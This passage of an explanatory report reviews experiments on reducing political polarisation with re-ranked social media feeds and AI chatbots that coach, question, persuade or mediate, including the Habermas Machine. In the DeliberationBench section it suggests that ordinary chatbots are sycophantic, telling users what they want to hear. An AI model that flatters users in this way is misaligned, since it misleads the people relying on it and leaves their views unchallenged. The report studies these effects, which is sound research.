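| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 |

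An asterisk marks a result statistically significant at the 5% level, meaning chance alone would produce a result this large less than one time in twenty.

The researchers preregistered a pooled analysis comparing everyone who got a new ranking with the control group. Affective polarisation fell by 0.027 SD on an index that combines the feeling thermometer with questions about having friends in each party. On the thermometer alone, the gap between the two parties narrowed by 1.5 points, from a typical value of about 40.

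Pooling gave the study enough people to detect a very small effect. The result shows that a set of changes chosen by informed researchers can reduce polarisation on average, but because it is pooled, it doesn't show which of them a platform should adopt.

The effect is probably real and certainly small, but the evidence for it is not secure. The 1.5-point change in the thermometer gap is significant only at the 10% level. The change in the index is significant at the 5% level, with a p-value of about 0.02, but the index was one of ten primary outcomes, and a strict correction for testing ten would require 0.005. However, all five estimates are in the same direction, which is also the direction Piccardi and colleagues found. Because the five share a control group, their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent results would be.

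Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5-point effect in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge with the 2.1 points that Piccardi and colleagues found, but the two figures measure different things. The 2.1 points are all extra warmth towards the other party. The 1.5 points combine slightly more warmth towards the other party with slightly less towards people's own, in about equal measure, and neither change was significant by itself. The gain in warmth towards opponents was therefore probably less than 1 point.

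#### What the separate rankings suggest

Two of the five rankings significantly reduced polarisation on their own: Add News, and the one that moved bridging posts up and toxic posts down. The ranking that only moved bridging posts up did not. This could mean that demoting toxic posts matters more than promoting bridging ones, which would fit Piccardi and colleagues' result. But the two bridging rankings did not differ significantly from each other, so demotion may have added nothing.

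Diverse Approval comes closest to the idea behind Community Notes. It had the weakest effect of all, but it was a poor test of bridging-based ranking. Community Notes uses ratings from real people who disagree, while Diverse Approval used an LLM's guesses at what an average Republican and an average Democrat would value, which the researchers did not systematically check. The standard was also undemanding, since a post qualified if the LLM gave it at least 3 out of 5 for both parties.

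Add News was meant to make people better informed, but it did not make participants better at telling true headlines from false ones. If it did reduce polarisation, it may have done so by diluting the rest of the feed, or by changing the tone of what people read about politics rather than what they knew.

#### What did not improve

Several outcomes that one might hope would follow from warmer feelings did not change:

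- support for partisan violence
- beliefs about the other side's support for violence
- empathy with the other side
- well-being
- knowledge of the news

General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. The null result on violence matches the survey experiments in which warmer feelings did not increase support for democratic norms.

Users reported slightly worse recent experiences on the platforms. An index that covered experiences such as learning something useful or seeing something bad for the world fell by 0.038 SD, and Add News and Challenging Stereotypes account for most of the drop. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team's own summary, suggests that the cause may be the lack of a proper round of user testing, or that more news about the other side is "just kind of a downer". The ranking that moved toxic posts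 down looks like the best of the five, because it reduced polarisation and raised trust without a significant loss in user experience.

#### Who took part, and for how long

More than 17,000 people installed the extension, but 9,386 kept it for at least a week and 3,739 answered the final survey. People left the treatment and control groups at similar rates, so the comparison is still fair. But the results come from people willing to keep a research extension on their computer for months, who may be unusually patient or interested in the subject.

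The sample was 62% Democratic or Democratic-leaning, but the effect on polarisation was about the same for Democrats as for everyone else. The restriction to desktop computers is a bigger limitation. Participants needed to do only 30% of their social media use on a desktop, so many probably spent much of their time on their phones, where the ranking was unchanged. The effect might have been larger if all their feeds had changed.

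The longest treatment that any survey captured was a little over four months, although the study is described as lasting six months. The two bridging rankings began in early September 2024 and the other three in October, and the final survey took place in mid-January. The estimates also draw on a survey just before the election, when the three later rankings had been running on Facebook for only one or two weeks. The study therefore does not show a steady effect over half a year, though it covers a far longer treatment than the one week that Piccardi and colleagues tested.

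### Whether calmer feeds cost platforms their users' time

A platform that lives on advertising will be reluctant to adopt a ranking that drives people away. One field experiment suggests that it has reason to worry. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2022), in *Toxic content and user engagement on social media*, hid toxic posts from some users' feeds, and engagement fell. As Stray and colleagues note, this is causal evidence that toxic posts draw engagement. Earlier studies had only shown that the two go together. (An experiment like this depends on a classifier to decide what is toxic, and such classifiers have biases of their own.)

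Reordering posts may reduce engagement less than hiding them does. The 2024 version of the paper by Piccardi and colleagues reports no significant change in time spent, reposts or likes, although likes and reposts tended to be lower with calmer feeds. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* says the study found a slight drop in engagement, with less time on X and fewer likes.

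The Prosocial Ranking Challenge gives the most hopeful, if puzzling, figures. According to its headline results, the new rankings reduced daily desktop use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes and of Reddit by 0.20, but increased use of X by 0.32. Participants averaged about 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook, 1.8 on Reddit and 3 on X, so the changes were roughly 7% to 11%. Stray and colleagues conclude that we cannot assume platforms have already found the best trade-off between profit and social benefit.

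The headline figures, which are meant to cover all five rankings, match those for the two bridging rankings alone to within a thousandth of a minute on every platform, and the paper does not explain why. A simple average across the five gives an increase of only 0.13 minutes a day on X and decreases of 0.29 on Facebook and 0.12 on Reddit. The increase on X may therefore come mainly from particular rankings, as Diverse Approval reduced time there by half a minute a day.

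Time spent is also a poor measure of whether people like a feed, as the earlier audit of Twitter found. Researchers running an experiment on Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders build their own feeds, asked users directly. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that 2,000 people used one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and the "diversified" feed demoted toxic posts and people who post constantly, and favoured constructive dialogue. After the election, users of the diversified feed enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed. This result is better than the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's, possibly because Bluesky's users are different, or because demoting a few very loud accounts annoys people less than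 replacing posts they would have seen.

### Removing the algorithm and changing its target

The experiments differ in so many ways that no single comparison settles why their results differ.

| Experiment | Platform | Change to the feed | Treatment before final survey | Affective polarisation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook, Instagram | Chronological order | 3 months | No detectable change | Meta altered the usual feed during the study |
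| Nyhan and colleagues | Facebook | Fewer like-minded sources | 3 months | No detectable change | Same unusual period |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X | Algorithm switched on or off | 7 weeks | No detectable change | Users had chosen their original feeds |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X | Hostile posts moved down or added | 1 week | About 2 points in each direction | Short, with wide margins of error |
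| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, Reddit, X | Five new rankings | 3 to 4 months | Gap 1.5 points narrower | Desktop only, many dropouts |

The most likely reason is that a chronological feed is an imprecise way to reduce hostility. It stops the platform from picking out hostile posts, but it still shows every hostile post by anyone the user follows, and the algorithm may have influenced whom they follow. On Facebook and Instagram, it even increased the amount of political content. Showing fewer like-minded sources doesn't necessarily reduce contempt either, because posts from the other side can be just as contemptuous. Piccardi and colleagues' extension targeted contemptuous posts directly and removed nine-tenths of them from view. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team also think that the choice of algorithms most likely explains why they found an effect where the Meta studies did not.

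In the Bluesky experiment, however, the engagement feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. So on some platforms, switching to chronological order does remove a good deal of hostility. Users of the engagement feed also came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, though they did not necessarily dislike that party more themselves. William Brady, who led the study, says in Northwestern University's account that engagement-based ranking shapes the "informational environment" more reliably than what individuals do.

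The results may also conflict less than they seem to. For people who switched X's algorithm on, Gauthier and colleagues estimated a change of −0.004 SD on an index of partisanship and affective polarisation. Their p-value implies a margin of error of roughly 0.04 SD either way, and the pooled effect in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, 0.027 SD, is within that margin. An algorithm could therefore add about as much hostility as a better ranking removes without an experiment of that size detecting it. Only the larger shifts that Piccardi and colleagues found clearly need explaining, and the lower bounds of those estimates are close to zero.

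### Authors who do not know the feed has changed

A local politician with 20,000 followers, whose angriest posts get the most likes and reposts, might have had one or two participants in these experiments among her readers. Her likes and reposts would have looked the same, so she would have had no reason to write differently. If the platform demoted hostile posts for everybody, she would notice the drop within days.

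Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to do more than their experiment did, partly because it would reach phones as well as desktops, which is hard to dispute. They also cite research in which less polarised people like and share less polarising posts, so making one person's feed less polarising would improve their friends' feeds too. The Bluesky experiment gives little support to that idea, because two months on the engagement feed did not significantly change what people posted, liked or shared.

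Their remaining reason, that politicians, journalists and other prominent authors would adapt, could matter most and is the hardest to predict. A politician might start writing posts that her opponents can read without taking offence. Or she might learn which wording the classifier scores highly and write that her heart goes out to the decent people whom these crooks have fooled, which expresses compassion but is still an attack. Ranking posts by their wording encourages this second response, while ranking them by approval from real opponents should be harder to game, since the people she has called fools or crooks would not approve of the post.

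An experiment to measure how authors respond would have to change the feeds of whole communities at once, so that most of an author's readers share the same ranking. Platforms could do this by randomising across towns or countries. Outside researchers can try it only where they control the feed. Some of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are building GreenEarth, an open-source system that will let Bluesky users choose feeds of this kind. However, people who choose a calmer feed may already be calmer.

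Platforms already change everyone's ranking at once, usually without a control group that outsiders can study. In August 2026, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said that angry replies had led people to see more "ragebait", posts written to provoke anger, and that X had therefore changed how it predicts replies to favour posts by friends. According to 404 Media's *X's algorithm feeds off ragebait and impacts Democrats more, study finds* (2026), Bier said the change had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. If that is right, X has changed its feed more than most of these experiments could, and the studies from 2023 and 2024 describe an algorithm that X no longer uses.

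## Experiments with AI that coaches or debates one person

Software can intervene in people's conversations as well as change what they read. Suppose a woman in the thread about closing the high street to cars is about to post that cyclists are parasites. An AI coach would suggest a politer wording before she posts. A questioning chatbot would ask her privately what led her to that view. A chatbot that argues back would give her reasons to think the closure might be good for the street.

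Researchers have run randomised experiments on AI that coaches people, questions them or argues back. Coaching improved conversations but did not change policy views, while questioning and arguing back often moved those views towards the centre. Feelings towards opponents improved in some experiments, but the improvement faded wherever researchers measured those feelings again.

### Coaching people who are talking to each other

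In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,574 Americans and paired people who disagreed about gun laws for an online chat. In randomly selected pairs, one person had an assistant that ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. When that person wrote a message of more than four words, the software held it back and offered three rewordings, and it did so again at every other turn. One restated the partner's point to show it had been heard, another acknowledged the partner's view as legitimate without agreeing with it, and the third made the message more polite. The writer could send any of these, edit them or keep the original.

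People accepted two-thirds of the assistant's 2,742 suggestions. In chats where at least one suggestion appeared, the partners of people using the assistant rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher than people in chats without it, on questions such as whether they felt understood. These partners also became more willing to respect and listen to opponents in general, by about 2.5 points, or about 6 points in chats that reached the full four suggestions. The people who used the assistant gained about as much respect for opponents but did not find the conversation better, which makes sense because the rewording was for the other person's benefit.

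Participants' views on gun laws changed slightly during the chats, but no more with the assistant than without it. Argyle and colleagues had predicted this and see it as a strength, because the tool improved the conversation without pushing anyone towards a position. They measured respect for opponents rather than warmth towards them, which gives only indirect evidence about affective polarisation.

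The 6-point figure is less reliable than the others. Only 44% of participants were in chats that ran to the intended length, and comparing them with people in equally long chats without suggestions is fair only if the suggestions did not affect who stayed. The researchers found no lasting effect when they contacted participants again nearly three months later.

Because the assistant mixed three techniques, the experiment shows little about which features of a message matter most. Tobias Heide-Jørgensen, Gregory Eady and Anne Rasmussen tested this in a separate study, described by the University of Copenhagen (2025). Just over 3,300 people in the United States and Britain wrote a social media post on an issue they cared about and then saw a counterargument by GPT-4. The researchers varied the counterargument's tone, use of evidence, openness to compromise and the party it seemed to come from,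 then assessed the quality of people's replies. King's College London's *The key to better online debate* defines a high-quality reply as one that gives a reasoned justification and avoids toxic language and partisan attacks.

A respectful tone raised the share of high-quality replies by 9 percentage points, according to The Decoder's *Respect instead of sarcasm*. Using evidence instead of emotional appeals added 6 points, and showing willingness to compromise added 5. Combining all the helpful features raised the share from 24% to 47%. The writer's apparent party made little difference, which is encouraging for coaching because a coach can change a message's tone but not the writer's party.

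Participants' core views again did not change. The Decoder mentions only a slight drop in polarisation, and only when the counterargument came from the participant's own side. The 6 points for evidence are also harder to interpret, because a coach that adds statistics supplies part of the argument, whereas one that makes a message politer leaves the argument unchanged.

### Questioning people about their own views

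A Socratic chatbot asks people to explain and justify what they already think. The working paper *Beyond argumentation* reports two preregistered experiments with such a chatbot, which had 5,000 participants in total. Both ran on deliberation.io, a platform built for research on deliberation. The first was about gun restrictions based on mental health. Some participants answered the chatbot's prompts by arguing for their position. Others wrote down their reflections, or used an AI that either helped them manage their emotions or only corrected their grammar. People with extreme positions moderated them more after the Socratic dialogue than after any of the alternatives.

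The comparison groups matter because extreme answers tend to soften without any treatment. Someone who picks either end of a scale can only repeat that answer or move inwards when asked again, so a few careless answers are enough to produce an apparent shift to the centre. Random assignment accounts for this drift because it affects every group alike.

The second experiment covered abortion, handgun regulation and voter ID, and compared the Socratic chatbot only with grammar correction. People with extreme views again became more moderate. They also donated more across party lines and endorsed fewer extreme comments, so the change was not limited to survey answers. The effect was largest for abortion, where the two parties already agreed most. It barely spread to issues participants had not discussed, and after a month it had lasted only in some cases. A platform that wanted to reduce issue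 polarisation this way would probably have to hold a separate conversation about each issue, and perhaps repeat it.

This result is surprising because going over the reasons for a shared view usually makes people in like-minded groups more extreme. The Socratic dialogue may have a different effect because nobody else adds new arguments for the same side and there are no allies to impress. An analysis of the transcripts found that participants considered other perspectives more, though the quality of their arguments did not improve.

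Views became more moderate mainly among people who had little confidence in their opinion, were easily swayed by political elites and seldom talked to people from the other party. Participants felt as much in control as those in the comparison groups. But people who are easily swayed by political elites might move back just as quickly when a politician they like takes a harder line.

### Chatbots that argue for the centre

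In December 2024, Walter asked Americans how much the next administration should support Ukraine (*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, 2025). The scale ran from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (whatever it takes to help Ukraine win), with 4 meaning the current level. Walter excluded people who chose 4, and the remaining 811 chatted for up to six minutes with a bot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Walter instructed one version of the bot to persuade them to choose 4.

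Of the people who talked to that version, 32.8% moved closer to the midpoint, compared with 9.1% in the control group. Most people in both groups did not move. The gap between liberals and conservatives narrowed by 15%, from 1.86 points to 1.58, but hardly changed in the control group. About a month later, Walter surveyed 70% of the participants again under another researcher's name, so that they would not connect the two surveys, and the shift towards the centre was still there.

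Participants' feelings towards people with different views changed much less. They said they understood these people better, but they did not feel warmer towards them or think them more similar in their moral values. They also enjoyed the chat less and trusted the bot less than the control group did.

The control group makes these results hard to interpret. Walter calls its bot neutral, but the bot was instructed to validate people's opinions and leave them with "stronger confidence in their chosen stance". The experiment therefore compares a bot that pushed people towards the centre with one told to reinforce their existing views. A truly neutral chat might have moderated some views by itself, so the persuasive bot's own effect may be smaller than the comparison suggests. The difference in enjoyment may also arise because people like being told they are right.

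Walter's second experiment, in August 2025, compared the bot with two other ways of delivering the same arguments about immigration. Some participants chatted with a person who would earn a dollar for moving them towards the centre, and others read a list of the arguments. The average distance from the midpoint fell by roughly 10% overall. The list produced the largest drop, but the differences between the three methods were not significant. People enjoyed talking to the bot more, but that did not make it more persuasive.

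Even the 10% may be too high, because the second experiment had no untreated group and leaving out everyone who started at the midpoint makes some drift towards it likely. On affective polarisation, people who had talked to the bot saw opponents' moral values as closer to their own by 2.9 points out of 100. But when participants could share a dollar with someone who disagreed with them, they gave away between 20 and 25 cents on average, whichever method they had experienced.

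### Persuasion is not facilitation

Walter's first bot reduced issue polarisation, but it did so by persuading people. Its instructions were to call the moderate position the best one and to end the conversation only once the participant was convinced. A facilitator, by contrast, succeeds if the discussion goes well, whatever people end up believing.

The bot's instructions also included different arguments for each side. For people who wanted to cut support, they noted that American aid to Ukraine came to only about 0.35% of GDP, and for people who wanted to increase it, that total American support had already reached about $175 billion. Both figures can be correct, and a facilitator would have shown both to everybody, because someone trying to make up their mind would want both.

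By the same test, the coach in the gun-law chats was facilitating, since it did its job whether or not anybody changed their mind. A Socratic chatbot is also facilitating if it asks everyone the same kind of question and stops whether or not they have changed their views, because any shift towards more moderate views is then a by-product. It becomes a tool of persuasion if its developers keep adjusting the questions until more people moderate their views, even if it never states an opinion.

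A shift to the centre is also not necessarily an improvement. Walter defends the midpoint as a neutral reference point because people who want less polarisation rarely agree on where everyone should end up. But the midpoint depends on which endpoints the survey's writer chose. If a fuel-tax scale runs from abolishing the tax to doubling it, the midpoint is to leave the tax as it is. If the scale runs from abolishing the tax to quadrupling it, the midpoint is to double it. A bot instructed to move people to the midpoint would therefore argue for today's tax in one survey and for doubling it in the other.

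The centre is also wrong on some questions. In *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel do not consider depolarisation a worthwhile goal when one side's position is racist, sexist or otherwise opposed to a democratic constitution. Meeting halfway would then require a minority to give up some of its equal rights. In ordinary disputes, a person with a strong view may have looked into the matter more carefully than people in the middle. Movement on an opinion scale cannot show whether someone has learned something or been talked out of a well-founded opinion.

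### Manner, party labels and feelings towards opponents

How politely a chatbot argues with people seems to largely determine whether they come to like their political opponents more. Hruschka and Appel ran two experiments in early 2025 with 1,035 Americans. Participants gave their positions on four issues (Ukraine, guns, energy and the budget deficit), and a chatbot based on GPT-4o-mini argued against each person's most extreme position. One version was blunt. Another hedged its claims, acknowledged the participant's points and asked questions, a style known as active listening. A control group chatted about firefighters.

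Both versions of the bot that argued made people's positions less extreme than the control chat did, by 0.28 SD for the blunt version and 0.27 SD for the listening one. These figures combine both experiments; in the first alone, the groups did not differ significantly. The arguments seem to have reduced issue polarisation whether or not the bot listened.

The effects on feelings were different. After talking to the listening bot, people rated those who disagreed with them 0.23 SD warmer on the feeling thermometer than the control group did. Their ratings were 0.55 SD warmer than those of people who had talked to the blunt bot, which implies that the blunt bot made feelings colder than the control chat about firefighters did. A chatbot can therefore reduce issue polarisation and increase affective polarisation in the same conversation. People were also more willing to speak to a human opponent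 after talking to the listening bot than after talking to the blunt one. The researchers measured these effects straight after the chat, so nobody knows how long they lasted.

In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters which party a chatbot claims to support. In September 2025, 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each described their position on an issue of their choice, then had up to four exchanges with a GPT-4.1 chatbot. The chatbot spoke as a supporter of either their own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them. The baseline was a chatbot from their own party that agreed with them, which the researchers consider closest to everyday political talk.

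A chatbot that spoke for the other party and agreed with the participant worked best. It narrowed the gap between participants' thermometer ratings of the two parties by 5.3 points, from a starting value of 47.5, and 4.3 of those points came from greater warmth towards the other party. A chatbot that spoke for the participant's own party and disagreed with the participant narrowed the gap by 3.1 points, mainly because participants cooled towards their own party.

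Neither conversation changed participants' own views, so issue polarisation stayed the same. But after a chat with an agreeable opponent, participants perceived the parties as 9.6 points out of 100 closer on their chosen issue. That might correct an exaggerated impression or create a false one. Each participant rated a statement of their own, so no opinion poll was available to check their guesses, and the "Republican" who agreed with a Democrat was a character the researchers had specified in advance.

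The 5.3-point difference is also measured against talking to a like-minded partisan. If that conversation makes people more hostile, part of the difference comes from avoiding that harm, not from any benefit of the other conversation. On a five-point satisfaction scale, people rated the agreeable opponent 0.28 points lower than the agreeable ally, and the disagreeing ally 0.80 points lower. They were also less willing to have such discussions again.

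#### Arguing one's own side or the other

In classroom debates, students who argue against their own opinion often become less polarised. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works with a chatbot in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*. Of their 527 American participants, 469 argued with a GPT-5.1 chatbot, typically for about 16 minutes, and 58 wrote an essay alone. Some argued for their own view while the chatbot opposed it, and others played devil's advocate while the chatbot defended their real view. Two weeks later, the researchers invited everyone who had passed their quality checks to a second session on a different issue.

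Arguing for one's own side against the chatbot worked better than playing devil's advocate. It moved people's policy positions 0.20 SD further towards the other side and narrowed the difference between their opinions of allies and opponents by a further 0.21 SD. Compared with writing an essay for one's own side, it moved positions 0.43 SD further and narrowed the difference in opinions by a further 0.33 SD, though the second result fell just short of statistical significance. For devil's advocates, the chatbot worked no better than an essay. Zhu and colleagues suggest that hearing a fluent defence of their real opinion discouraged them from reconsidering it. Averaged over all versions, the chatbot had no advantage in reducing affective polarisation.

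The improvement in feelings had gone by the second session, but people were then thinking about opponents on a new issue, so this is not a clean test of how long it lasts. People who argued their own side with the chatbot were 0.35 SD less supportive of democratic norms afterwards than those who wrote the corresponding essay. That difference may be partly an artefact, because 44% of answers were already at the top of the scale and could only fall.

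### Short follow-ups, paid participants and the wish to please

| Study and design | Comparison | Policy views | Attitudes to opponents | Later check | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argyle and colleagues: coach | Chat without the coach | No extra change | More respect | Gone after nearly 3 months | Better for the partner |
| *Beyond argumentation*: questions | AI grammar correction | Extreme views moderated | More donations across party lines | Mixed after 1 month | Equal sense of control |
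| Walter, first experiment: arguments for the centre | Bot that confirmed people's views | Closer to the midpoint | More understanding, no extra warmth | Policy shift remained after 1 month | Less enjoyable |
| Hruschka and Appel: arguing and listening | Chat about firefighters | Less extreme | Warmer | None | More willing to chat again than with the blunt bot |
| Kim and colleagues: agreeable opponent | Agreeable ally | No change | Gap 5.3 points narrower | Gone after 1 month | Less satisfying |
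| Zhu and colleagues: arguing one's own side | Essay | Closer to the other side | Borderline improvement | Feelings rebounded within 2 weeks | AI tasks slightly more demanding |

Changes in policy views seem to last longer than changes in feelings, though the evidence for this is thin. The clearest lasting effect is Walter's, and it came from the design that most plainly set out to persuade. One reason could be that people keep information they have learned, while the glow of a pleasant conversation wears off. In Walter's second experiment, people who said they had learned something new moved further towards the centre, and enjoyment made no difference once learning and trust were taken into account. (These are correlations, and people who had already moved may have been readier to say that they had learned something.)

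Some of the immediate effects may come from people giving the answer they think researchers want. Walter argues that this is unlikely to explain the first experiment's effect, because at 0.42 SD it is about three times the usual size of such distortions. But the usual figure may not apply when one bot spends six minutes telling people which answer is best and another tells the control group that their first answer was fine. The disguised follow-up is much better evidence that some people really changed their minds.

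The experiment by Kim and colleagues is better protected against participants trying to please the researchers. Everyone had the same kind of conversation, so participants would have had to guess which mix of party and opinion the researchers expected to work. Kim and colleagues still treat their immediate results as an upper limit on any lasting change.

Another problem is that most of these participants came from online panels that pay members to take part in studies, and they stayed in conversations that many people would have left. Zhu and colleagues paid about £18 an hour and still removed 27% of the completed first sessions for poor quality. More than a third of eligible participants did not return for the second session, and women and Republicans were more likely to drop out. Unpaid users can leave whenever they like, so if the conversations that reduce hostility are also the less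 satisfying ones, the people who keep using such a chatbot may be those who needed it least.

### Ordinary chatbots compared with deliberative polls

Most people who discuss politics with an AI use a general assistant that has not been instructed to depolarise them. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compared the influence of such assistants with that of deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, a representative sample of citizens answers a survey, reads balanced briefing material, discusses the issues in small groups, questions competing experts and then answers the survey again. The researchers regard this as a fair way for opinions to change, whichever direction they move in.

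In the experiment, 4,088 Americans each chatted with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters discussed one of 12 policy topics, and the rest talked about travel. The policy topics covered 65 proposals from four earlier deliberative polls, on matters such as taxes, energy, voting and chatbots. Policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of participants in them said their views had changed. Average opinion on the proposals tended to shift as it had in the polls. The travel group showed no such pattern, so the resemblance came from discussing the issue and not just from using a chatbot.

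The average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale in the deliberative polls. After the chatbot conversations, it was 0.03 points larger, which is indistinguishable from no change.

Two interventions can shift average opinion by the same amount but have different effects on the gap between parties. Suppose Democrats' average support for a proposal starts at 8 and Republicans' at 4, with equal numbers in each party. If a deliberative poll leaves Democrats at 8 and moves Republicans to 5, the overall average rises from 6 to 6.5 and the gap falls from 4 to 3. If a chatbot moves both parties up by half a point, the overall average also rises to 6.5, but the gap stays at 4.

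Hewitt and colleagues suggest this may be because chatbots are sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear more than human opponents would. Their experiment did not test this, and deliberative polls differ from a ten-minute chat in many other ways, including the briefing material, the experts and the time spent. But the explanation fits the result for the devil's advocates, who gained nothing from a chatbot that defended their own opinion. It would also explain why designs with deliberate disagreement narrowed policy differences while ordinary assistants did not.

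The six models had similar influence on opinion, even though participants rated some as clearly more accurate, compelling and enjoyable than others. How much users like a chatbot is therefore a poor guide to how much it changes their opinions, and a company that tracks only satisfaction could miss a shift in its users' politics. Larger studies, in which researchers told models to persuade, have produced bigger shifts. The resemblance to deliberative polls is reassuring about the direction of influence in 2025, but it covers only people's final opinions. As the researchers point out, a chatbot can lead people to the same conclusion as a deliberative poll through a very different process.

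## Experiments with AI that drafts statements a group can accept

The chatbots described so far each dealt with one person's opinion. The dispute over the high street ends only when people who disagree can accept the same plan, and an AI mediator is meant to help them find one. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reports their experiments with it, which involved 5,734 people in the UK. The team named it after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who in their reading held that rational people will reach agreement if they deliberate under ideal conditions.

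### How the Habermas Machine works

Members of the group never talk to each other. Each deals privately with the software, as in caucus mediation, where a mediator meets every party alone before making a proposal to all of them. A group usually has five members and spends about 15 minutes on a question:

1. Each member takes five minutes to write an opinion with reasons, 65 words long on average.
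2. One LLM, the generative model, drafts many candidate statements from these opinions (32, for example).
3. A second LLM, the reward model, uses each member's opinion to predict how that member would rank the candidates.
4. The software runs a simulated election with the predicted rankings and shows the group the statements that do best.
5. Members rank those statements themselves, and a real election under the same rules picks one.
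6. Each member writes a private critique of the winner.
7. The software drafts revised statements from the opinions, the first winner and the critiques. Members vote again, then choose between the first winner and the revised one.

Both LLMs began as copies of Chinchilla, an older DeepMind model. The researchers trained the reward model on rankings by earlier participants, and the generative model on statements that participants had rated highly. With this training, Chinchilla did better than a prompted version of the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, reports that the simulated election contributed most to winning the group's endorsement.

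### An election with five voters

Suppose the software has drafted three statements about the high street:

- A: close it to cars at all times.
- B: close it to cars, but let deliveries in before ten in the morning.
- C: keep it open to cars.

The reward model predicts these rankings:

| Residents | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A | B | C |
| 3 | B | A | C |
| 4 and 5 | C | B | A |

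If only first choices counted, A and C would tie with two votes each and B would come last with one. The Habermas Machine instead uses a ranked-choice rule, such as the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs. Residents 3, 4 and 5 prefer B to A, and residents 1, 2 and 3 prefer B to C, so B wins both comparisons 3–2 and is chosen. Sometimes no statement beats all the others, for example when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The Schulze method then compares chains of victories, judging each chain by its narrowest win.

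The rule also handles near-copies, which are likely when one model writes 32 drafts from the same five opinions. Suppose the model adds a reworded version of A, and resident 2 ranks it first. If only first choices counted, C would now win with two votes against one each for the other drafts, even though three of the five residents rank it last. B still beats every other draft in pairwise comparisons.

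All this depends on the predicted rankings being right. If the reward model wrongly predicts that resident 3 prefers A to B, A wins both its comparisons and the group may never see B. Such mistakes do more damage if they mostly affect the same people. Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that LLMs may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English, and suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions about them.

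### Competing with human mediators

To compare the software with people, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators had some training and earned a bonus each time the group preferred their statement. The other members saw one statement by the mediator and one by the AI, and preferred the AI's 56% of the time. The AI's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against the mediators' 105, and length affected the ratings. But members still endorsed the AI's statements more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

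A separate panel of 155 people found the AI's statements clearer, more informative and less influenced by the writer's own opinion. Tessler and colleagues also list perceived fairness among the AI's advantages, but in their detailed results the panel saw no difference in whether the statements summed up the opinions fairly or included the minority view.

The AI's drafts did modestly better than those by motivated amateurs. The experiment didn't compare the AI with a professional mediator, who would ask people what they meant and try out wordings on them. The human mediators had no critique round, so they could not revise their drafts. The AI's speed may matter more in practice than this margin, since it needs seconds where a person needs several minutes.

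Critiques improved the AI's statements. In three further sets of groups, with 1,692 people in total, members preferred the revised statement to the first one between 64% and 68% of the time. To test whether members favoured the revision just because they had put more work into it, the researchers ran another experiment in which some of the second-round statements came from software that had no access to the critiques. Members ranked the statements that drew on their critiques higher.

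### What an eight-point gain means

Tessler and colleagues measured division with an index of group agreement, which is the percentage of members who agree with a proposal minus the percentage who disagree. In a group of five, a 3–2 split scores 60 − 40 = 20, a 4–1 split scores 60 and a unanimous group scores 100. One person changing sides can therefore add 40 points.

After mediation, the index rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points in the three sets of groups, or about 8 on average. That is equivalent to one person switching sides in every five groups, or one person in 25. More people may have moved, since moves in opposite directions cancel out. After each question, participants reported 30% of the time that their view had moved closer to the group's, and 60% of the time that it had not changed.

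The share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6% in one set, but this is largely the same movement as the 8.6-point shift, although it looks much larger. If all the additional unanimous groups had started at 4–1, they would account for 15.8% × 40 = 6.3 of the 8.6 points. Much of the gain may therefore come from lone dissenters changing sides, perhaps because the statement answered their concerns or because it showed them how isolated they were. Members write and vote in private, so they face less pressure to conform than in a face-to-face discussion, but the statement still gives them a good idea of where the others stand.

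Reading other people's opinions was not enough to produce this convergence. In 75 other groups, 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and group agreement did not change. The researchers recruited these people separately, so the comparison is weaker than one based on random assignment. In an exploratory analysis, they also found similar convergence when a human mediator's statement won, which suggests that a good compromise text produces convergence whether a person or an AI writes it.

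### Minority views in the text and in the vote

A mediator that maximises endorsement could simply write for the majority. To check for this, Tessler and colleagues used software that turns a text into numbers and places it on a line between "disagree" and "agree". The minority made up 29% of members on average, so if the majority's opinions are at +1 and the minority's at −1, a statement that gave everyone equal weight would sit at 0.71 − 0.29 = 0.42. The first statements gave the minority a weight of 0.29, equal to its share. After the critiques, its weight was 0.36, which moves the statement to 0.28, closer to the minority. A plausible reason is that people who dislike a draft have more to criticise.

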